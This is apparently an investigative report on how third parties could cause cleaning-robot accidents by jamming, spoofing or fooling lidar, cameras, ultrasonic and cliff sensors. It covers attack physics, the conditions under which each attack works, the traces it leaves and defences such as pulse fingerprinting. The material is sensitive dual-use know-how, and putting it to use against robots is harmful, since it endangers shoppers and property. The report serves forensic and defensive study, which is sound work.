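# Attacks on a cleaning robot's sensors as a possible cause of accidents

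## How a cleaning robot senses a room and who could interfere

A cleaning robot vacuums, sweeps or scrubs a floor without a person steering it. Its sensors measure the room, and its software turns the measurements into a map, a path and commands to the wheels. Anyone who can disturb the sensors can therefore change where the robot goes without altering its software. Researchers have shown this on other machines. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reviews 71 papers on feeding robots false sensor data, covering driverless cars, drones and automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that carry goods around warehouses).

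When a cleaning robot falls down a staircase or hits a shopper, an investigator may have to decide whether a third party caused the accident or whether it had an ordinary cause. A third party is someone other than the maker, owner or operator who acts on the robot from outside its software. An ordinary cause is a fault, a design limit, or something in the surroundings that nobody set up to disrupt the robot. To tell which it was, the investigator first needs to understand what the robot measures and how.

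### Two example robots

This report uses two machines as examples throughout. The first is a home robot vacuum, a disc weighing a few kilograms that often works while its owner is out. Its details come mostly from a Xiaomi vacuum's specifications and from iRobot's documentation for the Create 3, a programmable robot based on its Roomba.

The other is a floor scrubber in a shopping centre. Kärcher's *KIRA B 50* manual describes a typical one, which is about a metre long, somewhat taller, and weighs up to 285 kg. Its top speed when driving itself is 3.6 km/h (one metre per second). An employee teaches it a route by steering it round once, starting from a printed code on the wall, which the machine uses to locate itself. The machine then repeats the route and steers around new obstacles. Tennant's *T7AMR (Battery) Rider-Scrubber Operator Manual* (2018) describes a machine that works in much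 the same way and travels at about 2.5 mph (4 km/h).

### The sensors, one by one

**Lidar** measures distance with laser light. The sensor sends a pulse and times its reflection, usually while a spinning reflector sweeps the beam around, according to *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* by the review site RTINGS. The distance is $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the round-trip time, so a wall three metres away returns the pulse after 20 nanoseconds. One sweep gives an outline of the room at the height of the sensor, which the robot uses to build its map, locate itself and detect obstacles. The sensor's height therefore affects what the robot can detect. Tennant mounts one lidar about 4 inches (10 cm) from the floor and another at about 36 inches (91 cm). Kärcher tells users that its scrubber does not detect anything lower than 15 cm.

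A **camera** records light and colour but not distance. Some robots track fixed features from one image to the next to work out their own movement while they build a map. Building a map while finding one's place in it is called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), and robots can also do it with lidar. Other robots pass the image to a perception model, a trained network that picks out objects or free floor. Tennant's scrubber also uses a side camera to scan the code on the wall.

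A **depth camera** measures the distance to each point in its view. One kind projects an infrared pattern and works out the scene's shape from how the pattern falls on it. Another times the light's return, as lidar does. On a scrubber, the depth camera covers the space between the lidar's slices. *Can you trust robotic floor scrubbers to be safe?* (2023), a sales page from the manufacturer Nilfisk, presents lidar and depth sensors as layers of redundancy. That redundancy is limited because both sensors depend on light, so one source of glare might affect both.

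An **ultrasonic sensor** also calculates distance from an echo's travel time, but it uses sound instead of light. Sound is nearly a million times slower than light, so the echo from an object three metres away takes about 17 milliseconds to return. Hartwell (2022), whose company sells such sensors, points out in *Sensor breakdown* that they work in any lighting and regardless of an object's colour or transparency, which makes them useful for detecting glass. A vacuum can use a short-range version to tell carpet from hard floor by the strength of the echo.

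The **infrared cliff sensor** faces downwards and keeps the vacuum from falling down stairs. It sends infrared light at the floor and measures how much returns. The software infers height from the strength of this reflection, so a very dark floor can look like a missing one. Xiaomi lists an effective range of 1 to 10 cm for its four cliff sensors. In a sample from iRobot's *Hazards Detection* documentation, all four sensors read about 2,200 in the robot's own units, where a higher number means a stronger reflection. Kärcher's scrubber uses a laser scanner to detect drops and makes a safety stop when it finds one.

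The robot also limits its speed to 0.306 m/s so that it can stop in time at a drop, according to iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* page. If it brakes at 0.9 m/s², the default limit on its commanded acceleration, it needs about 5 cm to stop from that speed, compared with 12 cm from its full speed of 0.46 m/s. Its cliff sensors are only at the front, so it cannot detect a drop while reversing. The software therefore lets it back up only briefly, and normally only after it has driven forward.

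The **bumper** detects collisions, which on the Xiaomi vacuum block an infrared beam. Cheap vacuums have relied almost entirely on the bumper to steer. AV-TEST (2019), a German security-testing institute, described them as driving straight ahead until the bumper forces a turn.

**Wheel encoders** measure how far each wheel has turned. If the left and right wheels have rolled $d_L$ and $d_R$ and are a distance $b$ apart, the robot has moved forward by about $(d_L + d_R)/2$ and turned through $(d_R - d_L)/b$ radians. Wheels can slip on the wet floors where a scrubber works, and the encoders then count distance the robot didn't travel.

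The **inertial sensor** measures rotation and acceleration. It doesn't need a view of the room, but small errors add up over time. The Create 3 combines inertial readings with data from the wheel encoders and an optical sensor that measures movement over the floor. The resulting estimate of the robot's own movement is called odometry, and combining sensors so that one can correct another is called sensor fusion.

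### From one reading to the wheels

*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design for robots, from vacuum cleaners to semi-autonomous cars, with three connected layers, one for perception, one for navigation and planning, and one for control.

Suppose the scrubber is crossing the shopping centre at one metre per second and its lidar measures a distance $r$ of two metres to a bench that somebody has moved. The bench is at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead.

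1. *Perception.* The software turns the distance and angle into a point on the floor. It then marks that spot as occupied in an occupancy grid, a floor plan cut into small squares.
2. *Localisation.* To place the point, the software needs the robot's own position $(x, y)$ and heading $\varphi$. Odometry supplies a first estimate. Scan matching, which aligns the new lidar outline with an earlier one or with the map, corrects it. The bench then belongs at $(x + r\cos(\varphi+\theta),\; y + r\sin(\varphi+\theta))$.
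3. *Planning.* The taught route runs through an occupied square, so the planner computes a detour, or a stop if there is no room for one.
4. *Control.* The controller converts the new path into wheel speeds. The robot moves, and the next readings come from a slightly different place.

The formula in the second step can give a wrong result in two ways. If the distance $r$ is false, the bench appears in the wrong place or not at all. If the robot's estimate of its own position or heading is false, every correct reading is also put in the wrong place. A heading error of five degrees shifts a wall eight metres away by 70 cm. Xu and colleagues also distinguish a robot's own state from the state of its surroundings, and trace separate attack paths through each.

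Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Embodied AI* that perception errors grow as they pass through the later stages. This applies to sensor data that the vacuum processes through its map and planner, but some readings affect the wheels much more directly. iRobot's *Reflexes* page lists reactions to a bump, a drop or a hanging wheel that briefly override any other command. These reactions don't use the map, so a false position cannot switch off the cliff reflex, but a false cliff reading goes almost directly to the wheels.

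### How far the comparison with a car goes

Most research on sensor attacks concerns driverless cars, which have the same three layers as a cleaning robot, often with lidar and cameras in the first. The main differences are the setting and how much harm a mistake can do.

Satellite positioning does not work indoors, so the large literature on faking GPS signals does not apply to a cleaning robot. Xu and colleagues note that indoor robots rely on SLAM or inertial sensors instead, run slower, and tend to do less damage in a crash. They also say that automated guided vehicles, the closest relatives of a cleaning robot in their review, have few, low-end sensors because of cost. A robot with few sensors has less opportunity to detect a false reading by comparing one sensor with another.

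A 3.5 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s carries about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy. The loaded scrubber at full speed carries about 143 joules, roughly a thousand times as much, and a 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 145,000 joules, roughly a thousand times as much again. A vacuum may touch furniture all day, as many models do by design, but a scrubber must avoid contact.

A car that brakes on a motorway for a nonexistent obstacle can also cause a rear-end collision, but a sudden stop by a cleaning robot is nearly always harmless, with one exception described below.

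### Three kinds of interference

Each kind has its own point of entry in the chain:

- **Jamming** acts at the sensor, overwhelming or blinding it so that it returns no usable reading.
- **Spoofing** also acts at the sensor, giving it a false signal that it accepts as a real measurement.
- An **adversarial example** acts one link later, at the perception model: the sensor records the input correctly, but someone has designed that input to make the model give a wrong output.

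An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that works as an adversarial example in the physical world. Adversarial examples don't work on a robot without a perception model, such as a vacuum that steers by its bumper. Li and colleagues make the same distinction between attacks on the model and attacks on the sensor, but Xu and colleagues count stickers and placed objects as spoofing, so the boundaries between categories differ from paper to paper.

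### Who the third party might be

Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker can only alter the robot's surroundings or interfere with its sensor data, and cannot change its settings or install anything on it. This assumption excludes remote takeover, meaning control through the robot's software, network or cloud account, and leaves three kinds of access.

A person with *line of sight* to a sensor can direct light at a lidar or camera, or sound at an ultrasonic sensor. That person, or a device they have left, must be there when the accident happens. Someone who leaves *an object on the floor* or a pattern on a wall can be gone by the time the robot arrives. Someone who can *touch the sensor* can cover or smear it, which may leave physical evidence. Kärcher's scrubber has separate fault messages for dirt on its front, rear and cliff scanners, but a build-up of ordinary dust would trigger the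 same messages.

An attacker's motive slightly narrows down how they might interfere. A prankster wants a visible result, has a few minutes and is unlikely to spend much. Xu and colleagues put the cost of stickers at under $100 and of laser projection against lidar at over $1,000, so a prankster is unlikely to use the laser. A saboteur, perhaps a dismissed employee or a rival contractor, may know the scrubber's route and hours and be able to reach the machine while it is parked. A thief may only want to blind the cameras or steal the robot, in which case the accident is a side effect. Someone seeking compensation has to be present, needs the robot to touch them or their property, and will probably also be the main witness.

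Who could interfere with a cleaning robot depends as much on the building as on the motive. Thousands of strangers can come within sight of a scrubber that runs during opening hours, but hardly any can if it runs at night. A home vacuum works behind a locked door, so a third party there is a visitor, a resident who neither owns nor runs the robot, or a neighbour who can see in through the window.

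### The accidents in question

In Fuzhou, China, in December 2020, a shopping-guide robot reached a mall escalator, fell and knocked over passengers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 134*. A 285 kg scrubber could do much more harm. Makers do not promise that their sensors will prevent such falls. Philips (2021) warns that a home robot's drop-off sensors may sometimes miss a staircase, and SoftBank warns that the sensors on its Whiz cleaner may miss steps of less than 6 cm. Tennant says in its safety FAQ that one of its scrubbers detects ledges and stops if needed, but in its manual it tells operators to put a physical barrier in front of every staircase and escalator. An investigator should give the manual more weight and ask early whether the barrier was in place.

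Farber (2016) reported that a 300-pound security robot had knocked down a 16-month-old child at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, and, according to the child's mother, kept moving. Neither that robot nor the one in Fuzhou was a cleaner, but robotic floor scrubbers also work around people in such places.

Stopping is usually the safe response, but a scrubber that stops in front of an emergency exit creates a danger even when it is working as designed. Kärcher tells users to keep cleaning routes away from emergency exits, and to keep the machine out of hospital areas used for emergency transport because it may block the way.

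Low objects are the main concern for property damage. Tennant warns shops that its scrubber will run over anything less than 4 inches high, such as the flat base of a sign or an umbrella stand. It also warns that the robot may mistake a dip in the floor for a cliff and a raised patch for a wall.

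## How jamming blinds a sensor

Lidar, ultrasonic and cliff sensors all send out a signal and measure the small part of it that comes back. A matt wall scatters a lidar pulse in all directions, and the receiver collects only the light that lands on its lens. If the wall is a distance $r$ away and reflects a share $\rho$ of the light, a lens of area $A$ collects roughly $\rho A/(\pi r^2)$ of the pulse. With a one-square-centimetre lens and a wall three metres away that reflects half the light, that is about two millionths. A jamming light aimed straight into the lens loses nothing to scattering, so even a modest source can swamp the echo.

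The signal-to-noise ratio expresses this as a number. It is the power of the wanted signal $S$ divided by the power of everything else the receiver picks up, $N$. A jammer adds its own power $J$ to the noise:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{S}{N + J}$$

Suppose an echo is 20 times as strong as the background noise. If a jammer raises the total noise a hundredfold, the ratio of echo to noise drops from 20 to 0.2. The echo is as strong as before, but the electronics can no longer pick it out. Receivers usually accept an echo only if it exceeds the noise by a set factor. *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Xu and Liu, 2016) gives this factor as 6 to 10 decibels for car radar, about four to ten times the noise power.

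Jamming can also blind a sensor by saturating it. Every detector has a maximum output $M$, so for a signal $s$ and interference $j$ it reports $\min(s + j,\, M)$. A pixel value in an ordinary digital image ranges from 0 to 255. Once stray light alone pushes it to 255, a white wall and a black bin give the same value. Better processing may recover a signal buried in noise, but it can't recover a difference lost to saturation, because the raw reading no longer contains it.

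### Cameras under strong light

A camera doesn't rely on echoes, so strong light blinds it mainly by saturating its image sensor. Petit and colleagues blinded a car camera in the laboratory with ordinary commercial hardware (*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, 2015). When a robot's camera is saturated, its software receives a frame that is partly or entirely white. If the camera's automatic exposure reacts to the glare, the rest of the scene may turn nearly black.

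*Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of blinding as easy to detect, but the software has to check for it. A white frame has the right size and arrives on time, so it may not trigger an error code.

Depth cameras are vulnerable too. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, shone a laser at the depth camera of a small research car to weaken its obstacle detection and braking. They trained seven classifiers to recognise the attack from data recorded on the car. The best caught 89% of the attack samples, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The car is closer in size to a cleaning robot than a road vehicle is, but these figures measure how well the classifiers detected the attack, not how often the car hit something.

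### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras merge several exposures of the same scene, using short ones to keep detail in bright areas and long ones to keep detail in shadow. This technique, temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, works only if the lighting stays the same across exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsing light to add more light to some exposures than to others.

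They explain the result with a standard merging formula. The camera divides each exposure $I_j$ by its duration $\Delta t_j$ to estimate the scene's brightness, then takes a weighted average with weights $w_j$. If a pulse adds brightness $E_f$ to exposure $k$ alone, the estimate $\hat{E}$ becomes

$$\hat{E}' = \hat{E} + \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}\,E_f$$

A pulse of extra light can turn a camera's image black. The camera may adjust the picture as if the whole scene had become brighter, which can darken the output. Alternatively, the pulse may saturate the long exposure, so the software discards it and keeps only the underexposed frames.

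The researchers tested seven cameras indoors under four conditions: no added light, steady light of matching brightness, flashing at random frequencies, and the attack. Comparing the attack with the steady and random lights shows whether the timing of the pulses matters or only their brightness. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under attack than under each of these two controls.

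| Camera | Darker than under steady light | Darker than under random flashing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Intermittent dark frames |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole image goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Intermittent dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter image |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Mostly a brighter image |
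| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Raspberry Pi HQ (does not merge exposures) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

These percentages may overstate the effect on the images, because the steady and random lights had brightened the scene. On the Wyze security camera, median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack, so the typical attacked frame was only slightly darker than the unlit room. The camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in poor visibility, in all ten attack trials and none of the twenty control trials, which is better evidence than the change in brightness. The Raspberry Pi HQ result also shows that pulsed light disturbs cameras that do not merge exposures, though it rarely blacked them out.

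The eighth device was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance unit, in a parked car. In 23% of frames, the image area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by as much as 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign instead became brighter, amid glare. The unit's screen normally showed a green path, or a red one when something was in the way, but during the attack it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not examine the driving software or test a moving vehicle, so they did not show that the attack would cause a collision.

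A cleaning robot's vulnerability depends first on whether its camera merges exposures in this way, and then on distance and room lighting. On the iPhone, the effect shrank by about four fifths between two and eight metres, and it nearly vanished at 239 lux, which is dimmer than most shops during opening hours. A scrubber is therefore more vulnerable at night in a half-lit shopping centre than when customers are there.

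### Lidar under light of its own wavelength

A lidar filters out most light of other wavelengths, so a jammer has to use light of the lidar's own wavelength. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes how this light corrupts the lidar's measurements. For each direction, the lidar records how the incoming light varies over time, finds the strongest peak and converts its arrival time into a distance. When a jammer floods the receiver with pulses, the strongest peak is usually one of the jammer's, which makes the distance random. The software therefore receives a full set of randomly scattered points, with gaps only where the receiver is saturated.

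In road tests, jamming reduced the scores of three object detectors from between 44 and 67 out of 100 on stationary scenes to 0.1 or less. The recorded light still contained enough of the real reflections for a neural network to recover 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes.

These detectors look for the shape of a car, which random points don't form. A cleaning robot that marks every point as an obstacle could react differently. Suppose the false distances are spread evenly over 12 metres and a real bench stands two metres ahead. About one reading in six would put a false obstacle between the robot and the bench, which would probably stop the robot. But if the software deletes isolated points as noise, it may delete these too, and the floor would then appear clear to well beyond the bench. The outcome depends on the robot's filter settings, so an investigator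 needs to obtain them.

### Ultrasonic sensors under competing sound

Sound spreads out on its way to an object and again on its way back. The echo from a small object therefore weakens with the fourth power of distance, while sound straight from a jammer weakens only with the square.

Yan and colleagues jammed eight models of ultrasonic sensor, which failed in two opposite ways. Some reported an obstacle within 10 cm. These sensors count any sound above a fixed threshold as an echo, so the jamming noise registers as soon as they start to receive. Others reported their maximum distance, which indicates no obstacle. These raise their threshold when the surroundings are noisy, and the real echo is then too weak to exceed it. According to *SoundFence* (2021), if no echo arrives before a time limit, the sensor registers no obstacle nearby and starts the next measurement.

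In the 2016 tests, jamming made the parking systems of all the cars, from Audi, Volkswagen, Tesla and Ford, stop showing an obstacle they had detected a moment earlier, and they gave no alarm. A Tesla Model S drove into obstacles while parking itself. Jamming disabled the Tesla's parking display from up to ten metres away, but worked against its self-parking only from about one metre.

How seriously jamming affects a cleaning robot depends on what the robot uses the sensor for. A vacuum that uses ultrasound only to recognise carpet might set the wrong suction level. A false "maximum distance" reading is more serious on a scrubber that relies on ultrasound to detect glass, because the lidar may miss the glass as well.

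### Infrared cliff sensors under strong infrared

The patent *Robot obstacle detection system* describes a cliff sensor that emits modulated infrared light, which varies in a known pattern so that the electronics can filter out steady light from other sources.

The effects of strong infrared light described here are inferred from the design of cliff sensors, not from tests. If the light saturates a sensor that detects a pattern in reflected infrared, the pattern disappears, the software registers no reflection, and the robot reacts as it would to a cliff. A simpler sensor that measures only total infrared could fail the other way, registering the extra light as a strong reflection from a floor that isn't there. In either case, the light has to get underneath the robot, because the robot's body shades the sensor from most of the room.

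### What the robot does without the sensor

The safest response is usually to stop. According to Smartmi's support page *The robot voice broadcasts that the cliff sensor is abnormal*, its vacuum sounds an alarm and stops when the cliff sensor fails or dirt covers it. *REVIVE* (2026) lists two other options for driverless cars with obscured camera lenses, which are to rely on the remaining sensors or to continue in a restricted mode. One such restriction is driving more slowly. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, but that helps only if another sensor can still detect the obstacle.

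A robot that loses its lidar can also continue on odometry, which is reasonable for a metre or two. But without scan matching to correct it, a heading error of two degrees puts the robot 35 cm off course after ten metres, and wheel slip adds to the error. The risk is greatest on routes close to a staircase or a display.

Treating "no echo" as clear floor is the most dangerous response, but designers use it because a working ultrasonic sensor in a large empty hall receives no echo most of the time. A robot that stopped whenever this happened would never finish cleaning. Cliff sensors follow the opposite rule. For them, no reflection means no floor, so losing the signal stops the robot.

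In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) used malware inside a lidar, rather than jamming, to test how a full-size autonomous vehicle responds to two kinds of sensor failure. When the lidar stopped sending data, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When the data kept arriving on schedule but without the points from a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into the barrel, even though its cameras were working. For a jammed robot too, a sensor that visibly fails is less dangerous than one that keeps reporting an empty room.

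### The traces jamming leaves

Jamming normally starts abruptly, whereas dust builds up on a sensor over days. The number or spread of lidar points changes from one sweep to the next, or a camera frame turns white. A camera may also have recorded the jamming source as a bright spot, or logged a reaction such as the Wyze camera's spotlight.

The direction of the disturbance is more revealing, because a jammer has a position in the room. If the robot's heading is $\varphi$ and the disturbance appears at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, then $\varphi + \theta$ stays constant while the robot turns on the spot. If the cause is dirt or a crack on the sensor, $\theta$ stays constant instead. Bearings from two places on the robot's path cross at the source, so the investigator can work out where a person or device would have been. The heading should come from the wheels and inertial sensor,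 since jamming may have corrupted any estimate that used the lidar.

A jammer also tends to affect every sensor of one type that faces it, but not other types. If three ultrasonic sensors fail together while the lidar works normally, competing sound is a more likely cause than three broken parts, though a fault in a shared cable or circuit board could have the same effect. Yoshida and colleagues found a similar pattern inside a single lidar. The jammer's beam is wider than the sensor, so receivers that measure at the same moment record identical pulses, whereas real reflections differ between receivers. This comparison is not possible with a single-beam lidar, and most lidars discard the recorded light once they have calculated the distance. Evidence of the pulsed-light attack is also hard to obtain because it is in the separate exposures, which commercial cameras do not make available.

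A jammed sensor recovers when the source of the jamming stops. In the Tesla tests, the parking display returned to normal as soon as the jamming ended. If a sensor recovers without cleaning or repair, dirt and permanent damage are less likely causes. The interference may not have been deliberate, though, since sunlight and another robot's lidar also come and go.

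## How spoofing makes a sensor report something false

A spoofed sensor returns a wrong reading that looks normal, so the software has no immediate basis for rejecting it. A lidar's readings are distances, and the way to falsify them depends on how the lidar measures them.

### How false light becomes a false distance

The lidars described so far calculate distance from a light pulse's round-trip time, using the formula $d = ct/2$. A pulse reflected by a wall two metres away returns after about 13.3 nanoseconds. The receiver can't identify the light's source. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that any light arriving during the measuring window looks like a legitimate echo. If a stronger false pulse arrives after 20 nanoseconds, the lidar reports three metres instead of two. Each nanosecond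 of error changes the measured distance by about 15 cm.

Triangulation, which is common in home robots, doesn't time anything. A laser and a small camera sit side by side, a distance $b$ apart, and the laser spot appears in the camera image at an offset $x$ that shrinks as the wall gets further away. If $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, the distance is

$$d = \frac{fb}{x}$$

Suppose $fb$ is 40 pixel-metres. An offset of 20 pixels then puts a wall at 2.00 m, and an offset of 19 pixels puts it at 2.11 m. The same one-pixel error matters much more at long range, adding less than a centimetre to the measured distance of a wall half a metre away but 44 cm to that of a wall four metres away.

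False light can mislead this kind of sensor by making a second, brighter spot in the camera image. Because the sensor calculates distance from the spot's position rather than the light's arrival time, the software puts the false point where the laser beam would cross the camera's line of sight to the light source. As the sensor spins, the false points should line up in the direction of that source. This prediction comes from the geometry; the lidar experiments described below did not test it, because they all used or simulated time-of-flight sensors. An investigator should therefore find out early which kind of lidar the robot has.

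### Obstacles added, obstacles removed, positions shifted

To add an obstacle, an attacker makes the lidar report points where nothing stands. The simplest way is to send the lidar's own pulse back with a delay. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) note that this cannot create an object closer than the attacker's device, or in a different direction from it, because the pulse has to reach the device before it can return. To make a false obstacle appear closer, the attacker needs equipment that predicts when the lidar will fire next. Researchers could add only about 10 false points in 2017, but Sato and colleagues added more than 6,000. A cleaning robot that treats every point as an obstacle might stop for just a few false points.

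An attacker can also remove an obstacle from the readings of a lidar that keeps one distance per beam, because the lidar loses the true distance when it accepts a false one. The false distance can be far beyond the real object, or so short that the lidar discards it as below its minimum range. Fukunaga and Sugawara's *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (2024) describes the second method. A distance that is too long does extra damage on a robot with an occupancy grid, because the software usually marks every square the beam has crossed as free. If a bench stands at two metres and the lidar reports five, the map shows clear floor where the bench is. Many papers also count floods of random pulses as removal attacks, but those are jamming by the definitions used here.

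The third effect is to *shift* the robot's estimated position. False points far from the robot's path may be harmless as obstacles, but scan matching also uses them to estimate where the robot is.

### How false points move the position estimate

Suppose the robot is standing still while scan matching compares two scans of 360 points each. Each point $p_i$ in the new scan has a fixed partner $q_i$ in the earlier one. A plain least-squares match chooses the shift $t$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert p_i + t - q_i \rVert^2$, and the solution is the average difference between partners:

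$$t = \frac{1}{360}\sum_{i=1}^{360} (q_i - p_i)$$

If 270 points are genuine and 90 are false, all 0.4 m out of place in the same direction, then

$$t = \frac{270 \times 0 + 90 \times 0.4}{360} = 0.1 \text{ m}$$

The robot hasn't moved, but its estimated position shifts by 10 cm.

Most practical programs discard pairs of points that are too far apart. With a limit of 0.2 m, the program discards all 90 false pairs and the shift returns to zero. In practice, a few false points will lie close enough to some other real point to be kept, so the position may still shift a little.

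An attacker can get round this limit by moving the false points gradually. If the points move 0.1 m between scans, every pair stays within the limit and the match is wrong by 2.5 cm. A program that compares each scan only with the previous one adds up these errors, which reach half a metre after 20 scans.

The shape of a room can also give a few false points a disproportionate effect on the robot's estimated position. In a long corridor, for example, a scan might have 330 points on the side walls and 30 on the end wall. The side walls look the same however far along the corridor the robot is, so only the end wall fixes its position in that direction. Many programs account for this by measuring each point's distance from a wall surface instead of from a single matching point. If spoofing shifts the 30 end-wall points by 0.15 m, the estimated position along the corridor shifts by the same amount,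 although 92% of the scan is correct.

In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) found both weaknesses in a simulated driverless car waiting at a traffic light. The car's software estimated its position by matching lidar scans to a stored map. When the false points slid slowly along a wall, the estimate moved by about the same distance. In a scene with a single cottage, changing 5 of the 305 points left after filtering produced an error of about 13 m. False points in the middle of the road had no effect because the map had nothing nearby to match them with.

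The error also remained after the false points stopped, because the software started each new match from the previous wrong position. In the jamming tests, by contrast, sensors recovered once the interference ended. Spoofing in one place could therefore cause a scrubber to have an accident some distance away.

### Tests on real lidars

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) tested position shifting outdoors on a ground robot carrying a Velodyne VLP-32c, a lidar that scans in 32 layers. The robot followed a fixed route past the attacking device and located itself by lidar alone, without inertial sensors. They ran three widely used localisation programs and measured how far each estimated path strayed from the path without an attack.

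| Program | Error with points removed | Error with a false wall added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's main result, an error of at least 4.2 m with all three programs, applies only to removal attacks, which flooded the lidar with pulses. Spoofing in the narrower sense, which created a false wall, caused smaller errors, partly because the device could alter only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. That limit may not protect a cleaning robot whose lidar scans a single layer.

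The size of the error depended heavily on where the device was placed. In simulation, placing it at a position calculated from the shape of the surroundings gave average errors of 14.1 m for removal and 11.0 m for a false wall, compared with about 1.1 m and 0.7 m for random positions. The attack worked best in open places, where most of the useful points lay in one direction, and poorly where buildings surrounded the robot. A prankster who picks a spot at random would probably achieve little. An ordinary furnished room also seems fairly safe, because it has walls on every side.

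In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) then showed that such rooms are vulnerable too. They replaced the curved, stationary false wall with a flat or corner-shaped one that moved towards and away from the lidar. The new shapes push the match consistently in one direction, and the movement makes the errors accumulate, as in the gradual shift described above. In simulation, the attack caused a position error of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the stationary wall.

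The team also tested the attack indoors, in surroundings with plenty of features, using a 16-layer Velodyne VLP-16 lidar and an inertial sensor on a rig resembling a mobile robot. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with all three programs tested, two of which combine lidar with inertial data. But each figure comes from 100 runs of the software on recorded data, not 100 separate attacks. The test also measured an error in the calculated path, so it doesn't show whether a robot steering by that path would have hit anything.

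In both studies the attacker knew the robot's route and the type of lidar. This assumption is more realistic for a scrubber that repeats a taught route in public than for a vacuum in a private flat. Spoofing also requires precise aiming and timing throughout the attack, which Hallyburton and Pajic consider hard to sustain against a moving target. A cleaning robot's low speed makes aiming easier, but furniture and passers-by interrupt the line of sight.

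### Checking the lidar against the robot's own movement

False laser light doesn't affect wheel encoders or inertial sensors. The D-SLAMSpoof paper also proposes a defence, ISD-SLAM, that compares the movement calculated from lidar with the movement calculated from these sensors. It combines the disagreement about direction, $E_{\text{ori}}$, and the disagreement about speed, $E_{\text{speed}}$, in one number:

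$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{ori}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}$$

The weights $w$ set how much each disagreement counts. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the robot ignores the lidar's position estimate and relies on its motion sensors. Once the attack ends, it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one.

In simulation, the system caught 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Its weights came from a training course, and Nagata and colleagues say weights are hard to choose for an unknown route. This is less of a problem for a scrubber on a taught route than for a vacuum in a new home.

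The robot also can't rely on its motion sensors for long. Fukunaga and Sugawara cite an error of about two metres after 30 seconds, even for a highly accurate inertial sensor. Wheel encoders help on a dry floor, but the wheels may slip on a wet one, and the system would then detect a mismatch between its sensors' readings even without an attack.

Combining the sensors is a weaker defence than switching away from a suspect lidar. When Tanaka and colleagues added accurate inertial and speed data to their simulation, the largest error fell from 23.9 m to 7.1 m in one scene, but it stayed above 7 m in all four scenes. The false lidar position still had enough weight in the combined estimate to shift it.

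### Protections built into newer lidars

The VLP-16, which many spoofing experiments have used, fires its laser on a predictable schedule. Many newer lidars vary the timing at random so that several can work side by side without interfering. If a lidar shifted each pulse by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, false pulses meant to form a wall at one distance would scatter over 15 m.

Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars and could inject a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks could still fool industry-grade object detectors more than 35% of the time despite random timing. A flood of pulses needs no synchronisation and still hid objects from most of the newer lidars.

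Pulse fingerprinting is a stricter check, in which the lidar sends two pulses separated by an interval that changes with each measurement and accepts only echoes with the same interval. But a dense enough flood of fake pulses will contain some pairs with the right interval by chance. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used such a flood to remove at least 96% of the points within the attacked angle on three commercial lidars. They argue that a more elaborate fingerprint would either require more laser power, which could endanger eyes, or leave less power for measuring distant objects.

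Nonaka and colleagues instead vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval. Both pulses travel the same path and hit the same object, so they weaken equally and their ratio $r$ survives the journey. The receiver accepts a pair only if both measurements are close to what the lidar sent:

$$|\Delta\hat{t} - \Delta t| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat{r} - r| \le \epsilon$$

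Here $\Delta t$ is the interval, the hats mark measured values, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the permitted errors. In an indoor test with a person 40 m away, 73% of measurements survived the attack with the check, and none survived without it. The team applied the strength check afterwards to recorded data, so the prototype has not yet performed it live. They also say that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a further defence, since a relayed pair can have the right fingerprint.

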